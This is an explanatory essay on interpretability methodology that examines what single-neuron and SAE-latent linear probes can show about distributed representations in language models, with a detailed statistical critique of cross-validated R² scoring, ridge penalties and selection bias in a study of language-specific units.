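# What single-neuron linear probes can and cannot show about distributed representations in language models

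## Units, probes and distributed representations: the background

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers use to test whether a neural network's internal activity carries information about some property of the input. They run sentences through the network without training it further, record the numbers it computes, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers to a known label, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. If the weighted sum also predicts the label on new sentences, the recorded activity contains that information in a form that a linear model can extract.

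A probe can take as input all the activations in a layer or the activation of a single neuron. Fitting a separate probe to each neuron gives every neuron in the layer its own score. Concluding that a property is located in a neuron because its score is high, or that the property is spread out because all the scores are low, requires assumptions about what the activations are, what a probe does with them, and what "spread out" means.

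### What counts as a unit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. This running list is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, lightly simplified, the update at layer i is

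rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here aᵢ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The MLP maps the token's list of numbers to a different, usually longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the down-projection to get back to the length of the residual stream. The entries just before the down-projection are the MLP activations.

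"Unit" will mean one scalar of this internal state, and there are three kinds. An MLP neuron is one entry of the MLP activations. A residual-stream coordinate is one entry of rᵢ. An SAE latent belongs to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train afterwards on recorded activations. Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

where g is a nonlinearity, traditionally one that sets negative values to zero. It learns to rebuild x from f while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and there are usually many more of them than entries in x: the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues took for the model Llama 3.1 8B are of eightfold width.

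The word "neuron" can be misleading. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies used the MLP output, after the down-projection, as their neuron baseline. The architecture applies its nonlinearity to each MLP activation separately, which makes those axes a privileged basis, but it applies no such elementwise operation to the MLP output. A unit also has a different value at every token, so a researcher has to choose which token to read it at.

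### One neuron or the whole layer

Here the property is grammatical number. The benchmark that Arora and colleagues used contains sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". It also contains harder openings, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the upcoming verb is plural. The researcher must therefore decide which noun's number the label records. In this example, the label y is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.

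Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write a linear probe as Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations and the outputs are logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, one row of weights is enough. A joint probe for number then predicts

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

from all n units of a layer, and a single-unit probe predicts

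ŷ = wxⱼ + b

from unit j alone. Researchers can fit either one as a classifier or as an ordinary regression on the 0/1 label. Regression has the convenience that its score, R², is a share of variance: 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts the label perfectly.

### Decoding and encoding

Neuroscientists used this setup long before language models existed. In their terminology, a decoding model predicts a property of the stimulus from neural activity, and an encoding model predicts neural activity from properties of the stimulus. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes as decoding models. Encoding research mostly models one measurement at a time. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, describe univariate encoding models as approximating each recorded variable as a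 function of the experimental condition.

For one neuron and one property, the direction makes no difference to the score on the data used for fitting. The least-squares slope for predicting y from x is cov(x, y)/var(x), and the share of variance it explains is

r² = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) · var(y))

Swapping x and y leaves this unchanged. With equally many singular and plural sentences, the formula reduces to

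r² = (Δ/2)² / ((Δ/2)² + σ²)

where Δ is the gap between the neuron's mean activation on plurals and on singulars, and σ² is its average variance within each group. A neuron that averages 1 on plurals and 0 on singulars, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, gets r² = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Number accounts for half of the neuron's variance, and the neuron accounts for half of the label's. So a table of in-sample single-unit scores for number doubles as a table of univariate encoding scores. On held-out data the match is only approximate, because the two models make their errors in different quantities.

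Encoding models and probes differ once there are several predictors. An encoding model can use number, tense and sentence length together to predict each neuron's activation separately. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, count this as an advantage over probes, because a confounding property can compete with the property of interest to explain the neuron's activation within the same model. They also note that modeling one unit at a time is poorly suited to studying a code that involves many units.

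A joint probe fits all its weights at once, so the weight on each neuron depends on which other neurons are available. Suppose neuron A's activation equals number plus some noise, and neuron B's activation is that same noise. B has an encoding score of zero for number. But A − B is exactly number, so the joint probe gives B a weight as large as A's. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain scans, where a voxel (a small cube of tissue) with no information of its own can get a large weight by cancelling noise that it shares with informative voxels. Conversely, *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) notes that a unit that does pick up the signal need not get a large weight.

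*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* recommends interpreting only a model's accuracy, not its weights. This is sound advice, but a joint probe has one accuracy for the whole layer, which doesn't show which units carry the information. Much of the appeal of single-unit probes is that they seem to show this, since each probe is trained on one unit alone and has its own accuracy.

According to *Causal interpretation rules*, encoding models also allow unambiguous causal statements when the experimenter controls the stimulus. A researcher who changes "parent" to "parents" and sees a neuron's activation shift can conclude that the change in the input caused the shift, but not that the language model uses that neuron.

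### Local, sparse and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definitions of local and distributed representations. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

Their case for distribution was largely one of efficiency. Imagine units that each switch on when a feature falls inside some zone of a space, with the zones overlapping at random. If the feature has k continuous parameters, the accuracy with which n units locate it is proportional to

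n · rᵏ⁻¹

where r is the radius of the zones. For a feature with six parameters, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. Each active unit narrows the location down less than before, while the set of active units narrows it down far more. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding, and they were clear that it works only when few features are present at a time. They also thought distribution compatible with specialised regions, and described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In a language model, then, number could be confined to a few layers and still be thoroughly distributed within each of them.

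Sparse codes lie between local and dense codes. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the sparseness of a code of on/off neurons as the average fraction that are active at once. In local codes this fraction is very small, and N neurons can represent at most N items. Dense codes, with a fraction of about one half, can represent up to 2ᴺ items but are hard to decode. Foldiak and Endres also distinguish two measurements that are easy to confuse: how few units are active for a single input, and how selective a single unit is across all inputs. The two can differ. If every unit in a layer is a copy of one rarely active unit, each is highly selective, but any input that activates one activates them all.

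### Many units per property, many properties per unit

The 1986 definition combines two claims, that many units carry the property and that each unit carries many properties. Neither implies the other. The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished them, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his argument. A representation is *extended* if it uses many units for each item, and *superposed* if it uses the same units for many items. Van Gelder thought extension too weak to define distribution, and his thesis *Distributed Representation* (1989) argued that the essence of distribution is superposition, with many contents sharing the same space. According to the encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, his 1992 paper defined several notions of distribution by how the represented items correspond to the representational resources.

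The number of units that carry a property is independent of the number of properties each unit carries, as grammatical number illustrates. Suppose a layer has ten identical neurons that respond only to plural subjects. Ten units carry number, but each carries only that property. Foldiak and Endres would still call this code local, since their definition allows a small set of neurons per item. Now suppose instead that a single neuron's activation equals number plus twice tense, with plural and past coded as 1 and singular and present as 0. Its four possible values (0, 1, 2 and 3) identify both properties exactly, so this one unit carries both number and tense.

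If number and tense are balanced and independent, number contributes 0.25 to the variance of that last neuron's activation and tense contributes 1, so a single-unit linear probe for number gets r² = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The score is low even though the activation completely determines number, because the probe cannot subtract tense's contribution.

Scoring every neuron for grammatical number therefore addresses only half of the 1986 definition. Ten high-scoring neurons could be copies of a dedicated plural detector, or they could be part of a code that also represents tense, person and many other properties. To tell these apart, a researcher has to score the same neurons for the other properties.

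A stronger claim appears in *A theory of the brain*, which quotes the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe as saying that, under distributed coding, nobody can interpret an individual unit without knowing the state of the others. This claim is about what a unit's activity means, whereas a single-unit score measures only correlation, so probing single units in a distributed layer can still be useful even if Thorpe is right. For example, the activation of the neuron that mixes number and tense correlates with number, even though it doesn't mean "plural".

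### From scores back to codes

Jalouzot and colleagues explicitly state the usual inference for encoding models, which predict unit activity. If one unit encodes a feature locally, a model of that unit alone should predict its activity well. If many units share the feature, single-unit models should explain only part of the variance, and less than a model of the whole population. Based on this reasoning, they fitted 9,216 single-unit models, one for each of the 768 units in each of the 12 layers of the language model BERT.

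Small codes where the answer is known in advance help show how far the reasoning can be trusted. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note (not the 1986 chapter of the same title), Olah (2023) takes four from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, each a way for neurons to represent coloured shapes. The purely local code has one neuron for each combination, such as red circle or blue square. A "semi-local" code has separate neurons for colours and for shapes. A "semi-distributed" code uses sums of neurons, so that neurons A and B together might signal green. The most distributed code represents all the coloured shapes with four neurons, much as four bits can represent sixteen numbers.

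Olah observes that a linear probe for "red" succeeds on the purely local code, although nothing in that code seems to be a red feature. The single-neuron scores add to the problem. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, with all sixteen combinations equally common and one neuron for each. Each of the four neurons for red things then gets r² = 0.2 for "red", and each of the other twelve gets about 0.02. A joint probe adds up the four red neurons and gets 1. This layer would count as distributed by the inference, because its units score weakly and the whole layer scores perfectly, yet its code is as local as a code can be. "Red" does extend over four neurons here, but it is not superposed. It looks distributed only because the probe tests for colour in a layer that represents coloured shapes. In the semi-local code, a single neuron scores 1 for "red".

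Linear probe scores can also understate what the units encode. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words and "weg" and "lig" are not, with one unit for each letter in each position. Across these four strings, every letter that varies appears once in a word and once in a non-word, so every single-unit score for "is a word" is zero. The joint linear probe can't separate the words from the non-words either, because for any weights, the totals for "wig" and "leg" have the same sum as those for "weg" and "lig". A nonlinear function could separate them, since the letters completely determine whether a string is a word.

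In these examples, we knew the code and could derive the scores from it. With a real language model, researchers have only the scores for thousands of units and must infer the code from them. What can they conclude about a layer if every unit has its own score for number?

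## How a single-unit regression probe is fitted, cross-validated and scored

A single-unit probe's score depends on the unit's activity and on how the researcher selected units, averaged and scaled the activations, and compared predictions with the true values. When there are few items to predict, these choices can change the same neuron's score from nearly 1 to nearly 0 or below.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) investigated what a model's language-specific units encode. Their experiment is a useful example because it has very few items, each of which is a whole language. They tried to predict typological properties, meaning traits on which languages differ, such as word order, sound system or family membership. They fitted a separate ridge regression for every pair of unit and property, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B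 and Gemma-2-2B. The units were MLP neurons and SAE latents.

### Choosing the units

Verma and colleagues did not probe every unit. They first looked for units that are active mostly in one or a few languages, using a measure from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For a given neuron, let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each pₖ by their sum over all languages gives shares p′ₖ that add up to 1, and

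LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and on 5% of the tokens in each of three other languages. Its normalised shares are 0.8 for Hindi and about 0.067 for each of the others, so its LAPE is 0.72. A neuron that is equally active in all four languages has a LAPE of ln 4, or about 1.39. A lower LAPE therefore indicates that a neuron is more selective for language.

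The division discards the neuron's overall level of activity. A neuron active on 6% of Hindi tokens and 0.5% of the others would also have an entropy of 0.72. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Verma and colleagues used the same two cut-offs.

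SAE latents are active much less often than neurons, so they need different filters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) kept only latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. They then assigned each latent to every language in which its activation probability was at least half of its highest probability in any language. This left 540 latents specific to a single language, out of about two million in Llama-3.2-1B. Verma and colleagues raised this threshold from half to 80% of the maximum. A latent with probabilities of 0.5 in Russian and 0.35 in Bulgarian belongs to both languages at the half threshold, but only to Russian at the 80% threshold.

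Selecting neurons by LAPE affects the probe's scores, even though LAPE does not use the typological labels and so cannot leak them to the probe. Suppose a neuron is active in Japanese and silent in 15 other languages, seven of which share some property with Japanese. The squared correlation between neuron and property is 1/15, or about 0.07. A neuron that responds to only one language will score about this low for any property that half of the languages share, however the model represents that property. Real neurons are less extreme, but selecting by LAPE shifts the sample toward this extreme.

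### One number per language

To get the predictor, Verma and colleagues ran text from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, through the model in batches of 16. They averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens and sentences in a batch, then averaged the batches to get one number per unit and language. A latent with an activation of 2 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest gets the same number as one with an activation of 0.2 on all of them.

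Averaging over many tokens makes each number precise, but it doesn't add data points, because all the Hindi text together counts as one. The paper does not report how many languages the probes used. It lists 11 for an experiment on writing systems and "15+" for one on word order. If the probes used a similar number, each of the five cross-validation folds contained only two to four languages.

The targets came from lang2vec, a tool that turns typological, geographical and phylogenetic databases into vectors (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017, *URIEL and lang2vec*). Each column is one property, usually coded 0 or 1. The databases have many gaps, and the tool's PyPI page lists several versions of the syntax, phonology and sound-inventory columns, including averages over sources and predictions from a nearest-neighbour method. Verma and colleagues don't specify which version they used.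 They removed columns that had the same value for all their languages, and their final results cover genealogy, syntax and phonology.

### Fitting one slope

The least-squares slope is again the covariance of activation and target divided by the variance of the activation, now computed over the training languages only. With x̄ and ȳ for the two means over those languages, it is

β = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

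and the prediction for a new language with activation x is

ŷ = ȳ + β(x − x̄)

If the held-out languages contributed to x̄ or ȳ, the test would no longer be on unseen data.

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus λβ², which adds λ to the denominator:

β = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ)

Verma and colleagues set λ to 1 in order to stabilise the estimates, a reasonable aim with so few languages.

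The paper gives the regression equation as y = βx + ε, which has no intercept. Taken literally, this forces the fitted line through the origin, which can change the scores drastically. For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of 1.2 in each language that has some property and 1.0 in each of an equal number of languages that lack it. With an intercept and no penalty, the fit is perfect and R² is 1. Without an intercept, R² is 0.18. If the two activations are swapped, R² without an intercept falls to −0.18, though the neuron separates the groups equally well. The equation may be shorthand, since centring both variables beforehand makes an intercept unnecessary, but the paper doesn't mention centring.

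### Why the penalty depends on scale

The ridge penalty is proportional to the square of the slope, so it depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. If the activations are all ten times smaller, the slope must be ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty is a hundred times larger.

Write S for Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The ridge slope is the least-squares slope multiplied by c = S/(S + λ). On the data used for fitting, a unit whose correlation with the target is r then gets

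R² = r²(1 − (1 − c)²)

With 16 languages and λ = 1, the score of a unit that correlates perfectly with the target still depends on how much its activation varies. If the activation typically deviates from its mean by 1, then S = 16, c = 0.94 and R² is about 0.997. If the typical deviation is 0.05, then S = 0.04, c = 0.04 and R² is about 0.075. Both units carry the same information, but a researcher who looked only at the scores would call the first a near-perfect detector and ignore the second.

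The usual remedy is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation over the training languages. S then equals the number of training languages for every unit, so the penalty shrinks all the slopes by the same factor. Verma and colleagues do not mention doing this. Without it, a difference in score between layers, between models, or between neurons and latents can come entirely from a difference in the size of the activations.

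The penalty's practical effect depends on the unit. Andrylie and colleagues show two English-specific latents in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B whose activations reach 12.5 and 16.7 on individual tokens. If their averages over whole languages vary on a similar scale, a penalty of 1 hardly affects them. But cross-validation strengthens the penalty's effect on units that respond to one language. When Japanese is in the test fold, a Japanese-specific neuron barely varies across the remaining languages, so S and the slope are both close to zero.

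### Scoring unseen languages

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the languages into five groups, fits the slope on four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test fold once. The score on a test fold is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here the sums run over the test languages, and ȳ is now a baseline guess. The choice of mean for this baseline hardly affects the score when there are thousands of test items, but with only three it can affect the score more than the predictions do.

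Suppose 80% of the training languages have a property, and the unit's slope is close to zero. The probe then predicts about 0.8 for every test language. If the targets in the test fold are 0, 0 and 1, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 1.32. The squared deviations of the targets from their mean of one third add up to 0.67, so R² is 1 − 1.32/0.67, or about −1. If the targets are 1, 1 and 1, the squared errors add up to only 0.12, but the targets do not vary, so the formula divides by zero and the fold has no score. The first fold therefore counts heavily against the unit, while the second is left out even though its predictions were better.

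The alternative is to use the training mean as the baseline, as *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) does for survey data. In the example the training mean is 0.8, so both folds would score 0, as they should for a probe that has learned nothing beyond the average. Even the mean of the whole dataset is a slightly unfair baseline, because it includes the test items. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016) show in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* that when each item is its own fold, a model that always guesses the training mean gets an R² of 1 − (n/(n − 1))² against that baseline, which is −0.14 for 16 languages.

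Verma and colleagues do not say which baseline their R² uses. They exclude unit-property pairs whose R² is undefined, such as those where the target has no variance. Since they had already removed columns that are constant across all languages, the undefined scores probably came from test folds where the target was constant, which would mean the baseline was each test fold's own mean.

When 15 languages are split into five folds of three, a property that four or fewer languages have is always constant in at least one fold. If five languages have it, 92% of random splits contain a constant fold, and if seven have it, 62% do. The paper does not specify whether an undefined score in one fold removes the whole pair or is only left out of the average. If it removes the pair, whole properties disappear from the analysis because of how the languages happened to be split.

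A property that only one language in the sample has is hard to score with cross-validation over languages, which tests whether a relation holds in new languages, because one example isn't enough to establish a relation. Suppose Japanese is the only language in the sample from its family, and a neuron detects it perfectly. When Japanese is in the test fold, every training language has the target 0, so the probe predicts 0 for everything and that fold scores −0.5. In the other four test folds, the targets are all 0. If those folds are left out, the neuron's score for "belongs to this family" is −0.5. But according to its documentation, scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a standard Python function, by default returns 1.0 for constant targets if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 otherwise. With that rule, the average over five folds can range from −0.1 to 0.7.

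### Averaging the folds or pooling them

Verma and colleagues averaged R² over the five folds. The alternative is to pool the folds by dividing the total squared error by the variation of all the targets around their common mean, then subtracting the result from 1. Pooling the two example folds, with targets 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, gives a total error of 1.44 and a variation of 1.33, so R² is −0.08. That score is reasonable for a probe that guesses 0.8 when the true average is 0.67. Averaging would instead combine an R² of about −1 from the first fold with an undefined value from the second, whose targets do not vary.

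Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, compared these methods in simulations. One set resembled a single-unit probe, with one predictor and 20 to 100 observations. They generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and used ten folds. Pooling was unbiased and had low variance. Averaging with the training data as baseline was also stable but underestimated R² when the signal was weak. Averaging with each test fold's own variance gave highly variable estimates that were far too low in small samples and still somewhat too low with 100 observations.

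*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that fold averages describe performance on a random fold, whereas pooled scores describe performance on a random observation. In its example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on a fold of 10 cases and 80% on a fold of 90 gets 85% by averaging and 81% by pooling. Averaging makes sense when each fold should count equally, as one might want if the folds were hospitals. But nobody is interested in a random group of three languages, so for typological probes I see no reason to average scores rather than pool them.

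### Correlation, AUC and the difference of means

Several simpler measures involve little or no fitting, so they avoid the problems with scale and small folds. The correlation r between activation and target doesn't change when the activations are rescaled. The difference of means is the gap Δ from the previous section. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random item with the property has a higher activation than a random item without it. It depends only on the order of the activations, and 0.5 is chance level.

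The table compares these measures for the two perfectly correlated units from the ridge example and for the neuron from the previous section whose activation equals number plus twice tense. Each row gives in-sample scores for 16 items, half of which have the property, with λ = 1.

| Unit | Difference of means | r | AUC | Ridge R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, typical deviation 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.997 |
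| Perfect, typical deviation 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Number plus twice tense | 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Like ridge R², the difference of means grows with the size of the activations. Dividing it by the standard deviation within the groups removes this dependence. R² also depends on how common the property is. The plural neuron from the previous section, with r² = 0.5 on balanced sentences, would get only 0.26 if a tenth of the sentences were plural. Its AUC would be the same in both cases, about 0.92 if the activations are normally distributed. Ranking properties by R² therefore tends to place rare ones lower, even if the unit separates them equally well.

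When computed on all the languages at once, these measures show how well a unit separates the languages in the sample, but not whether a fitted rule carries over to new ones. R² on held-out data does test this. It also penalises predictions that are in the right order but far from the true values, which matters if the aim is to predict the value itself.

### What the typology probes found

Verma and colleagues scored each unit on each property, took each unit's highest R² within a family of properties, and averaged these maxima over units. Picking the best of many noisy scores raises the result, while small folds lower it, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. Comparisons between groups of units are more informative if the groups have similar activation scales.

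Scores generally rose with depth. Among the SAE latents of Llama-3.2-1B, genealogical properties were already decodable in early layers, while phonological ones emerged mainly in the deepest layers. Neurons showed the same broad pattern. Verma and colleagues conclude that the model builds up linguistic abstraction gradually. That may be right, but without standardised activations, scores could also rise because activations vary more in later layers.

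Neither neurons nor latents scored consistently higher. In Llama-3.2-1B, latents scored higher than neurons in early layers for all three families, but neurons matched or overtook them in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored higher throughout for genealogy and syntax, and latents did for phonology. Judging by these scores, a sparse autoencoder doesn't reliably concentrate typological information in single latents. Scale also matters most in this comparison, because neurons and latents come from different steps of the computation and have no common unit of measurement.

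The clearest result comes from a test of writing systems, in which Verma and colleagues transliterated text from languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese into the Latin alphabet and selected units again with LAPE. Most of the selected units changed. Units selected for both the original and romanized text had the highest typological scores for neurons and latents in both models, though the differences between groups were smaller for Gemma's neurons. Verma and colleagues infer that typological information is concentrated in units that do not depend on script. The scores could also differ because the groups represent different languages. Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet, kept more of its units than the other languages did, so the group selected for both versions of the text may contain more units for Latin-script languages.

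Shuffling the words in each sentence gave a different result. Neurons selected for both normal and shuffled text had about the same typological scores as neurons selected for only one of them. Latents selected for both scored lower than latents selected for only one. So units that are still selected when the input changes don't necessarily have high typological scores. A high score also doesn't mean that the model relies on the unit, and Verma and colleagues tested that reliance separately with ablations.

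The paper also compares each group with a baseline, which it defines in two ways. The figure captions define it as all the units selected under either condition, pooled across layers, while the appendix defines it as all the neurons in the layer. The first definition would test whether a group stands out among language-specific units, and the second whether it stands out among units in general. The results fit the appendix better. For Llama's latents in the shuffling experiment, the baseline was lower than all three groups, which a pooled average of those groups couldn't be if each unit counted once. The captions could still be correct if the groups were filtered further or averaged differently across layers. If the appendix is correct, part of the gap between the groups and the baseline may come from selecting units with LAPE, which favours units whose activity differs between languages.

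## What the best score among thousands of units is worth

The highest score among all the units in a layer usually overestimates how well that unit predicts the target. A unit can rank first because it carries information about the target, because it matches the target by chance on the sampled items, or both. Picking the highest score favours units that match by chance, and how much chance adds to the score depends mostly on the number of items.

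### The best of many chance correlations

Take a unit whose activation has nothing to do with the target. In a sample of n items, its correlation r with the target will still differ a little from zero. The usual test statistic for a correlation is t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), which rearranges to

r² = t²/(t² + n − 2)

If the items are independent and an unrelated unit's activations are roughly normal, its t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Its average r² is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.05 for 20 items.

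Now suppose there are 2,000 such units, independent of each other. The best unit's t will typically be close to the value that a single unit has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding in either direction. For 20 items this value is about 4.24, so r² = 18/(18 + 18) = 0.5. For 10,000 items it is 3.48, and r² is 0.0012. The table gives the r² that, on average, one unrelated unit in the set exceeds.

| Items | 100 units | 2,000 units | 100,000 units |
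|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |

With 20 items, the best score expected by chance rises from 0.50 among 2,000 units to 0.67 among 100,000. With 2,000 units, it falls from 0.50 to 0.12 when the number of items increases from 20 to 100. If a neuron scores 0.3 for grammatical number on 10,000 independent sentences, picking the best of many units can't explain the result, but the same score on 20 languages is unremarkable because chance alone can produce it.

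In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) correlated the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks whose correlations passed a high threshold, and those correlations averaged −0.87. By the formula above, the strongest of 3,315 independent chance correlations over ten days would be about 0.91 in size.

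### Cross-validation does not undo the choice

Cross-validation corrects for the fact that a fitted slope suits the data it was fitted to. It doesn't correct for choosing the unit. This is easiest to see when each item is its own fold and the regression has no penalty, because the held-out error for item i is then eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Here eᵢ is the error in the fit to all the data, and hᵢ is the item's leverage, a measure of its pull on the fitted line, which averages 2/n. If all items have the same leverage, the cross-validated score is

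R² = 1 − (1 − r²)/(1 − 2/n)²

With 20 items, an unrelated unit with the average r² of 0.05 scores −0.17 on held-out items, which correctly indicates that it predicts nothing. But the best of the 2,000 unrelated units, with an r² of 0.5, scores 0.38, even though it carries no information either. Holding out each item when fitting the probe doesn't prevent this, because the researcher chose the unit for how well its activations lined up with the targets across all 20 items. The coincidence is therefore in both the training folds and the test folds.

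*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how large the effect can be with joint probes on brain scans. Subjects looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgment tasks. The researchers first used all the scans to pick voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A linear classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they picked the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, while accuracy for the task fell to chance, which means the original task result was entirely a product of selection.

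### A weak signal in many units can look like a strong signal in a few

Vul and colleagues noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between personality questionnaires and activity in small parts of the brain. Given the noise in both measurements, they estimated that even a perfect underlying relation should produce a correlation of at most 0.74. They asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated and received answers for 53. In 28 of the articles, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire, kept the voxels above a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

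Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, responded that searching the whole brain in this way is a valid one-step test of where correlations exist. In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that the test is valid if the threshold properly accounts for the number of voxels. But they objected to the reported sizes of the correlations, and showed that researchers did interpret those sizes. One article had compared the 74% of variance explained by a brain region with the 16% explained by a questionnaire, though only the 74% came from selected data. In the one reanalysis they knew of, using separate scans reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, which cuts r² from 0.66 to 0.31. Their objection applies even more to probes, because R² measures size and hardly anyone reports it just to show that a relation exists.

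Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but put most of the blame on small samples. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, and a study of 20 people tests ten brain regions chosen in advance, with a significance threshold of 0.005 for each. A correlation has to reach 0.6 to count as significant. In his simulations, the significant correlations averaged 0.69. Choosing the regions in advance didn't prevent this inflation, because looking only at the significant results still selected the overestimates.

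Yarkoni's argument also bears on whether a code is local or distributed. If half the brain correlates weakly with a trait, researchers running a small study will find a couple of spots with very high correlations, miss the rest, and conclude that a weak, diffuse relation is strong and localised. The same can happen with single-unit probes. Suppose each of the 2,000 neurons in a layer has a true correlation of 0.3 with some property of languages, and so a true r² of 0.09. If their noise is independent and the sample contains 20 languages, the best neuron will have a measured r² of about 0.64, and a fifth of the neurons will score below 0.02. A few neurons would seem specialised, even though all of them are equally informative.

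### Comparing one maximum with another

The best score expected by chance grows with the number of candidates, so a larger set of units has an advantage in any comparison of best scores. With 20 languages, the expected best score would be 0.67 for a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 latents and 0.50 for a layer of 2,000 neurons, even if neither carried any information about the target.

The same calculation applies to one unit tested against many properties. With 20 languages, an unrelated unit's best r² is typically about 0.14 among 10 independent properties and 0.32 among 100. This affects the results of Verma and colleagues, who took each unit's best score in a family of properties (the family-wise maximum) and averaged these over units. Adding properties to a family raises this average, but adding units doesn't. Properties in the same family are often correlated, so the effective number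 is smaller than the actual number. Even so, if genealogy scores higher than phonology, the model may represent genealogy better, or the genealogy family may just contain more properties.

Comparisons within one family are safer, because all the units are scored on the same properties. Most of Verma and colleagues' conclusions are of this kind, including the rise in scores with depth and the high scores of units selected for both the original and romanized text. However, the best score a unit reaches by chance also depends on its pattern of activity across languages. With 16 languages and 100 unrelated properties, each shared by eight languages, a neuron active in only one language, like the Japanese one in the previous section, scores 0.07 on every property, so its maximum is also 0.07. A neuron with graded activity across all 16 languages would typically reach a maximum of 0.39 by chance.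 If the units selected for both versions of the text are active in more languages than the other units, their family-wise maximum would be higher even if they carried no more typological information.

Averaging over hundreds of units does not remove the effect of chance either, because all the units are scored on the same few languages and many of them respond to the same ones. A coincidence that raises the score of one Hindi-specific neuron will also raise the scores of other Hindi-specific neurons.

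Verma and colleagues compared their ablations with ablations of randomly chosen neurons, but they don't report an equivalent baseline for the probes, such as scores on shuffled targets. Without one, the probe scores can suggest where typological information might be easier to find, but they aren't enough to establish that a particular unit carries any, or that the model represents one family of properties better than another.

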